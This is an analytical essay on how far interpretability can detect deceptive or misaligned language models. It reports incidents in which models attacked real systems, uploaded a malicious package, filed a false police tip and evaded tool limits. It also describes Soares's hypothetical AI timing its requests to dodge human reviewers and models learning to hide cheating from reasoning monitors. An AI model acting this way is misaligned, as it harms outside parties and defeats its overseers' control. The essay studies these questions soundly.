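They have also tried to search more widely. In *Section 4b*, hugobowne reports that an automated system sampled transcripts during Mythos Preview's training and flagged some of them using features for concepts such as cheating, deception and distress. No team of people could read that much text. But the system's coverage depends on people having thought of the right concepts and on the autoencoder having features for them.

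Later the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. If models keep getting better at telling tests from real use, behavioural tests will become less informative and suppression experiments will matter more.

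Developers have also used internal analysis to investigate bad behaviour that testers had already found. In another Claude card, Anthropic describes isolated cases in which the model left out concerning information, and says it then investigated which features were active. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability work indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The behaviour alone might have suggested clumsiness, and a model that fails to represent a boundary needs different training from one that represents it and crosses it anyway.

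### What the release decisions rested on

These findings seem to have had only a limited influence on whether Anthropic released its models. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and the alignment assessment is one of several claims in that argument. Another is about what to expect before any testing, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model.

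Anthropic based its case for Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a comparison with Fable 5, an earlier model it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. Fable 5's hidden awareness of grading had evidently not prevented the judgment of very low risk. Comparing models this way is practical when a company releases several a year, but any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one.

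OpenAI's main evidence for GPT-6 Astra is behavioural. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also compares how the two models respond to difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

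Astra's 0% could be a result of the model recognising that it was being tested, a possibility that Anthropic tried to check for Sonnet 4.5. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra recognised tests in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. That does not show that recognition produced the 0%, but an experiment that suppressed the recognition could help to find out. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

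OpenAI also used probes for a narrower task, identifying refusals. A model that refuses to answer a question about a dangerous subject may score badly on a test of its knowledge, which makes it look less capable than it is. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI counted the refusals its probes identified as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. People can check the probes' results against the model's text.

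Google DeepMind has approached misalignment mainly by looking at what a model can do. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's treatment of the risk as exploratory, and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. This approach doesn't require understanding a model's goals, because a model that cannot evade its overseers is fairly safe whatever its goals are. It becomes less reassuring as the model grows more capable.

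The interpretability team at Google DeepMind also found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions after reasoning explicitly that its surroundings were artificial, and that in some cases this reasoning made such actions more common. Gemini often treated the scenario as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The researchers were able to study how Gemini interpreted the scenario because it wrote its reasoning down.

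### Problems that came to light in other ways

A major reason Potts doubts interpretability's contribution to safety is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's answers, apparently without a warning from any internal measurement. OpenAI then found the causes by informal analysis and changed the later stages of training and the system prompt.

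Flattery is easy to see without looking inside the model, so this case doesn't show that interpretability can't find concealed problems. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability to prepare for when such tests begin to fail.

A more serious failure became public in July 2026. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic explained in September how it found the incidents. An AI system searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. The company later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the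 search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

All of these discoveries came from records of what models had written and done. Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its interpretability results for Mythos 5 had indicated that the model took reckless actions while aware that they were transgressive, which was consistent with what happened. But the results did not indicate that the model would go as far as attacking real companies.

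In August, an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported another set of cases, in which Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a similar exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, investigated behaviour that the Institute had already made public.

That month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also described less severe behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade its browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

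Anthropic says it observed these actions during evaluations and internal use, and it classifies them by what Claude did, not by anything found in its activations. Each action would leave a trace in a log. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company was already running automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations by the end of August, so it probably found the website cases in much the same way. They show the value of reading transcripts and should not be credited to interpretability.

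In the best-known case involving a sensitive form, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. That instruction largely explains the tip without assuming a hidden goal, since submitting a tip is the obvious task on a page that invites them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Examining Haiku's activations could have shortened that delay only if somebody had first thought to check that run.

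### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

The Mythos 5 incident that most worried Anthropic is also the best test of whether internal analysis can explain a known problem. The model's task was to break into a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site people use to install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security firm's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation.

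In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and attributed the attack to the model's mistaken belief. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Much of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments. The investigators showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion from new evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The context seems to have biased its interpretation.

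The investigators then replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

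Anthropic's investigators also examined the model's activations with two tools. The first was the natural language autoencoder, which had helped agents find a planted goal. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations indicated that the environment was real. The second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where the model called the environment a simulation, words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored higher than normal at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other text.

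These results suggest that the model may have represented doubts that it did not write down, which behavioural experiments could hardly show directly. But the difference on the template lens is small. The autoencoder may also have been only summarising the text when it described some of the model's later answers as building a justification for continuing, because those answers did argue that the environment was simulated.

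An unreleased research model had also attacked real systems, and the investigators later asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 responses it indicated that it would not, but carried on with the task anyway. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these, and no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This contrast is encouraging, but it rests on only ten responses.

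Anthropic called its interpretability evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive. Its investigators put most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The replays also gave the clearer explanation, which the interpretability evidence supported but did not establish. When investigators changed what the model wrote about reality in these replays, its actions barely changed.

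Better internal tools could still have helped detect the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that read activations might have avoided this mistake. Before using one as an alarm, the company would have to know how often activations that suggest a real environment also appear when a model is in a simulation. Meanwhile, it has deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, all without anyone needing to know what the model believed.

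## What a search that finds nothing can show

Anthropic warned that finding no features for deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rule deception out, and the same limit applies to every internal check so far. Researchers who understand only part of a model can find a hidden danger if they look in the right place, but to show that the model has no hidden dangerous cognition, they would have to know that they had searched everywhere.

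### Why absence is harder to prove than existence

One good experiment can prove that a mechanism exists. Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones, so it can use a state as an intermediate step, whatever the rest of the network does. Zoologists knew coelacanths only as fossils and believed that they had died out with the dinosaurs, until a trawler caught one off South Africa in 1938. Failing to catch one, however many times people tried, could not have proved that they were extinct.

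To prove that a model has no dangerous mechanism, researchers have to account for both the whole model and the inputs it may receive. The mechanism may be in a part of the model they can't explain, or it may have been inactive on every input they tested. Even a complete account of a million prompts would not reveal a goal that becomes active only on some other prompt, and even someone with a complete list of features might not know how an unfamiliar prompt would combine them.

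*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up without noticing any difference. The difference appears only when you bring a magnet near. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a model depends on what they do to it.

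In May 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before concluding that it contained no circuits for deception. The question is hard partly because it is unclear what the percentage should measure. The test on artificial activations showed that an autoencoder can score well at reproducing activity but badly at finding concepts.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

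An empty search is still evidence, and its strength can be calculated. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model is dangerous. Let s be the search's sensitivity. If the search never gives a false alarm, then

probability of danger after an empty search = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, p is 10%. A search with a sensitivity of 25% catches 25 of the dangerous models. The other 975 models all pass, and 75 of them are dangerous, so passing lowers a model's probability of danger only from 10% to 7.7%.

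The table shows the result for other sensitivities and starting points. All the figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values for any commercial model.

| Sensitivity of the search | Danger 1% likely beforehand | Danger 10% likely beforehand | Danger 50% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 7.7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

People who disagree beforehand about how likely a model is to be dangerous will still disagree after an empty search. If the search has 90% sensitivity, someone who began with a 1% estimate of danger will probably be content to release the model, while someone who began at 50% will still think there is about one chance in eleven that it is dangerous. They could reach opposite decisions even if they accept the same experiment and the same formula.

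The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (1 − s)

How much a search that finds nothing can show depends on the share of dangers it misses. Raising the sensitivity from 25% to 50% reduces the misses by a third, but raising it from 98% to 99% halves them. The last few percentage points therefore matter a great deal, and they are probably the hardest to gain. Nanda tentatively suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By comparison, the agents found a planted goal 12 to 15% of the time, so a single attempt that found nothing would lower a 10% probability of such a goal to about 9%.

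False alarms make an empty search less reassuring too. If a search with 90% sensitivity also flags half of all harmless models, fewer harmless models pass, so the probability that a model is dangerous after an empty search rises from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

Doctors can estimate how often a cancer screening test misses tumours by following people with clear results and counting those who soon develop cancer. AI developers can do something similar when a missed problem shows up later, as it did when Claude models attacked real computer systems. But this count leaves out goals that stay dormant, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a catastrophe in order to improve the estimate.

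The alternative is to plant dangers and see how many the auditors find. To show with 95% confidence that a search has at least 99% sensitivity, it would have to find 299 planted dangers without a miss. *AuditBench* had 56 models, so even a perfect score would have shown a sensitivity of only about 95% or more at the same confidence. That calculation also assumes the models were independent tests, although they had only 14 behaviours among them.

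Even 299 successes would measure sensitivity only to the kinds of danger that researchers had thought to plant. Statistical formulas can account for the uncertainty of a small sample, but not for that of a sample drawn from the wrong population.

*Would this change your answer?* also points out that it is hard to judge how far to trust interpretability results in system cards, because companies use the tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. The paper suggests practising on similar questions that have checkable answers. A tool has to explain why a model did something unusual, and researchers test the explanation by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This would give some idea of the tool's reliability, but, as the paper acknowledges, only to the extent that the causes researchers can check through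 prompts overlap with those they want the tools to find.

The researchers who studied Haiku thought that finding no problems would justify only a "very modest update" towards safety in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. There was a significant chance that their methods had missed something. They could "get lucky" and catch a problem, but the gaps in their understanding were still too large for any guarantee. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They list false confidence among the risks that interpretability itself creates.

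### The cases an explanation leaves out

A search may have good sensitivity on average and still do badly at finding the dangers that matter most. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that a summary loses the rare cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, because no simple rule gets them right. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and "may cause them to overlook exceptions". If he is right, better tools will not entirely solve the problem, because researchers may still settle too soon on a simple explanation.

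Nanda's team at DeepMind describes networks similarly, as having some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clear part, but he isn't sure. His guess is more plausible for a deception carried out over weeks, which would probably require well-organised machinery for tracking what people know, than for a harmful reaction to one strange prompt, which might not require such machinery.

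Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 he thought that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would provide such safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He complained of a double standard, in which people noticed that a deceptive model could fake its answers but overlooked how much a search of its activations could miss.

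Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this problem with Nanda in an interview that July. Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, and that a new model might deceive people in a way that left different signs from the old one. Nanda did not dispute this. He wanted to correct the idea that people could be confident in a network once they had interpreted it, but said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". In the formula, he was defending a moderate value of s, which is useful for catching dangerous models but much less useful for confirming that safe ones are safe.

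### Deception without a deceptive part

The argument so far depends on a dangerous model containing something that a search could find. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a model may have no separate part responsible for deception. If deceiving the operators would help an AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover this one. It can do so by combining abilities that are each harmless on their own.

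Soares imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its training has taught it to abandon any line of thought that leads towards deceiving them. It notices that long and unfamiliar instructions cause delays, which are due to human review, but it stops whenever it comes close to considering how to avoid that review. A general routine for getting unstuck then translates the problem into an abstract network of points and links, the format it uses for strategy games. In that format, the AI finds that it can wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests before the long one. This avoids the reviewers, and nothing in its training against deception applied to the abstract version of the problem.

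The AI needs the same routine for innocent work, so its developers could not train the routine away without damaging the AI's ability to reason. A researcher looking for a deception feature would find only the expected features for scheduling and problem-solving. Soares says the details of his story are unlikely, and that he expects real systems to reason in stranger ways.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives a more general reason to expect difficulty. "The model is deceiving us" describes a system in terms of beliefs and intentions, but interpretability researchers describe it in terms of algorithms, and the parts of one description may not correspond to parts of the other. A chess program that searches through possible moves may know that one move is better than another, but no single variable contains that knowledge. The essay borrows the philosopher Gilbert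 Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is.

Sometimes the two descriptions match. The essay gives the example of a direction in a model's activations that reliably makes it refuse a request, and OpenAI's toxic persona feature is another. The essay therefore recommends breaking strategic deception down into the abilities it requires, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and pursuing a goal over a long period, and looking for each of those. This seems sensible, but a capable assistant needs most of the same abilities, so finding them does not show that the model is deceptive.

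Soares's argument shows that a single figure for a search's sensitivity can be misleading, because the same search might catch nearly every model with a malicious persona but no model of the kind he describes. His argument is theoretical, though, and the planted goals and personas that researchers have studied mostly left recognisable traces, so it doesn't show that looking for such traces is useless.

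A broader search might do better. If researchers had examined the imaginary AI while it was choosing a weekday, they might have traced the choice to information about which reviewers were on duty. But they would have had to examine that decision among all the others and recognise why it mattered.

### Tumours evolve under treatment

Cells do not try to mislead biologists, whereas in the worst case for AI, a model understands that people are examining it and has a reason to hide. Biology still offers a partial parallel, because pathogens and tumours evolve under treatment. Imatinib killed the leukaemia cells it could bind to, and the altered cells that survived took over, though they had no plan to resist the drug.

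Training can have the same effect on a network. Nanda told Wiblin that if developers train a model to keep a deception probe's reading low, the model might stop being deceptive, or might learn to represent deception in a form that is harder to study. He described an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers trained a model's written reasoning to look good. The model still cheated on programming tests fairly often but no longer wrote about it, so the training had made monitoring its reasoning a less sensitive way to detect cheating.

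Keeping some measurements out of training helps, but developers who keep adjusting a model until an alarm stops are still selecting for models that don't set it off, only more slowly. Using a test to decide which model to keep can therefore affect the problem being tested for, whereas a doctor can assume that a blood test won't change the disease.

A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately. Nanda thought this was possible but very difficult, since a model gets little feedback on whether it has fooled a tool that reads its activations. He said that if he were a prisoner planning an escape, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than a guard reading his notebook over his shoulder. In July 2025, he knew of no real evidence that models could do it. His argument depends on models getting little feedback, which is another reason not to train them against the tools.

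### Several imperfect safeguards

Defenders of interpretability have a good reply to much of this: nobody has to rely on one search. Nanda recommends several layers of protection with different weaknesses. A probe that uses little compute could run all the time and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detects something suspicious. Interpretability tools could also improve behavioural tests, as they later did with Sonnet 4.5. He argues that even a tool no more accurate than the others is worth having if it makes different mistakes.

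The arithmetic supports him. If one search with a sensitivity of 25% finds nothing, the probability of danger falls only from 10% to 7.7%. Ten such searches with independent misses would together miss only 5.6% of dangers, and if all ten found nothing, the probability would fall from 10% to 0.6%.

But if the ten searches all miss the same dangers, the last nine add nothing, and the probability stays at 7.7%. Even partial overlap limits how far it can fall. Suppose that three in ten dangerous goals would be dormant on every prompt the auditors use. Tools that only observe the model on those prompts could then never get the probability below 3.2%, however many the auditors use and however different the tools look. When auditors run behavioural tests and activation readings on the same conversations, the two methods are less independent than they seem.

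*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests using evaluations to draw out varied behaviour and interpretability to investigate what causes it. This makes the evidence richer, but interpretability then depends on the evaluations to supply the right situations. Auditors could reduce this dependence by studying the weights directly or by using interventions to activate mechanisms that their prompts leave dormant.

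Supporters of layered protection don't claim that interpretability alone could show that a model is safe. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes lie detection as an added layer of safety for models that developers don't yet fully trust, and says that relying on it alone would be risky. But the paper also says it is very hard to see how anyone could become highly confident in a model's alignment without effective lie detection, because a model may be able to game the other tests.

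### Are the objections too general?

Some critics go further and doubt that interpretability will contribute much to safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejects one of the main reasons people give for the work, auditing for deception. Dmitry Vaintrob's reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, restates the case against interpretability as three general objections.

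The first argument comes from cryptography. A network's weights could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible analysis would find it. Vaintrob accepts this but points out that training produces only networks that a gradual learning process can reach, and he expects those to be far less cryptic. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, yet software engineers routinely prove that particular programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, behave as intended.

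The second objection is that a complete list of everything in a network would take too much work to produce. Vaintrob agrees that nobody will or should explain a network down to every neuron. He hopes instead for *scale separation*, in which large-scale behaviour depends on small-scale details only through a few measurable quantities. For example, an engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand without following the vibrations of its crystals. He argues that deception is a high-level behaviour and that perhaps only a few such behaviours are active at each token, so checking all of them might take little work.

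Vaintrob is most sympathetic to the third objection, that the research won't be ready in time. He thinks the field resembles physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters had many new ways to probe atoms but did not know which of their discoveries were fundamental. He also thinks it entirely plausible that current methods are on the wrong track.

Vaintrob's reply succeeds against anyone who says that interpretability cannot work, but for that he needs only one believable future in which the objection fails. He says that he doesn't consider any of his stories more than 50% likely. He also says that a safety technique based on unproven assumptions is still a win if it happens to work. That is a fair attitude for someone choosing what to research, but it doesn't help a company whose search has just found nothing, because the company needs to know whether the assumptions hold for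 its own model.

Vaintrob and Soares also disagree about what deception would look like. If Vaintrob is right, deception would appear at some token as one of a few high-level behaviours, and a check there could catch it. In Soares's story, every step would pass the check, and only the combination of steps would be deceptive. Researchers could look for evidence by studying models that deceive people over long tasks and checking whether any single step reveals the deception.

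### What the pragmatic programme gives up

DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the difficulty by giving up on complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that "partial understanding sufficed" in its main example, in which Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The most effective intervention came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite the effort the field had put into sparse autoencoders.

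Finding something was enough. The team acknowledges that giving up on the rest is surrender in a strictly technical sense, but says its real goal is for advanced AI to go well. It is content with strategies that "ignore/bound the messy heuristics". Whether researchers ignore the heuristics or bound them matters greatly when they claim that something is absent. Researchers who ignore them can't say what those heuristics contain, though they wouldn't need to know this if they could prove a limit on the heuristics' effects. But even for the tiny networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

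The team also recognises that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. Similarly, some heart drugs suppressed irregular beats, but a trial found that they increased deaths. The team's answer is to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. This is good advice, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right failure.

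In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the programme judges research by two standards that don't fit together: whether researchers have learned something true about the model, and whether a safety measurement has improved. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, yet it has to compete with simpler methods on the second standard. Yogesh expects the second standard to prevail, so that only research that improves the measurements survives. He gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which don't show which part of an activation produced a description.

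Yogesh is probably right about the pressure, since prompting beat most internal tools in *AuditBench*. But the two standards need not be as separate as he makes them sound. DeepMind's team accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or recovering a goal that other researchers planted, so a good prediction counts under both standards.

Joshi and colleagues offer a more precise criticism, using refusals as their example. Researchers who find activations that predict when a model will refuse have shown only a correlation. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues don't reject the pragmatic approach, but they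 want its users to state when a success should carry over to new conditions. The value of an empty search depends entirely on whether its result carries over, because the danger it is supposed to rule out may appear only in conditions that nobody tested.

### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to keep the original goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month as DeepMind's essay, he compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print a few messages. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often discover that they had been making several false assumptions. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works will be more likely to notice when it is about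 to fail.

He says this is still far away. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker tests to measure progress. He admits that full understanding might be impossible.

No person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Gao might reply that a person needs only the details relevant to one question. But one reader of his essay argued that to be certain of the answer, you must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would overturn it, so a question about one behaviour becomes a question about the whole network. Backup parts and parts that oppose one another make the problem worse, because the effect of one mechanism depends on others that the researcher may not have examined.

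A reader of Nanda's argument proposed a possible way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit it contained. They would then no longer have to prove that the unexplained part was harmless.

The first difficulty is that an explanation can leave out some of a model's ability. Another reader replied that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Running Goodfire's small model on only the pieces marked as necessary also reduced its accuracy, and the researchers did not yet understand all of those pieces.

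Nanda raised a second difficulty, which would remain even if the work took fewer resources. A feature's exact strength can carry information that its label leaves out, and many parts that researchers understand separately can do something unexpected together. He estimated a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something unwanted in such a system, which is higher than the failure rate he had suggested for a highly reliable safeguard.
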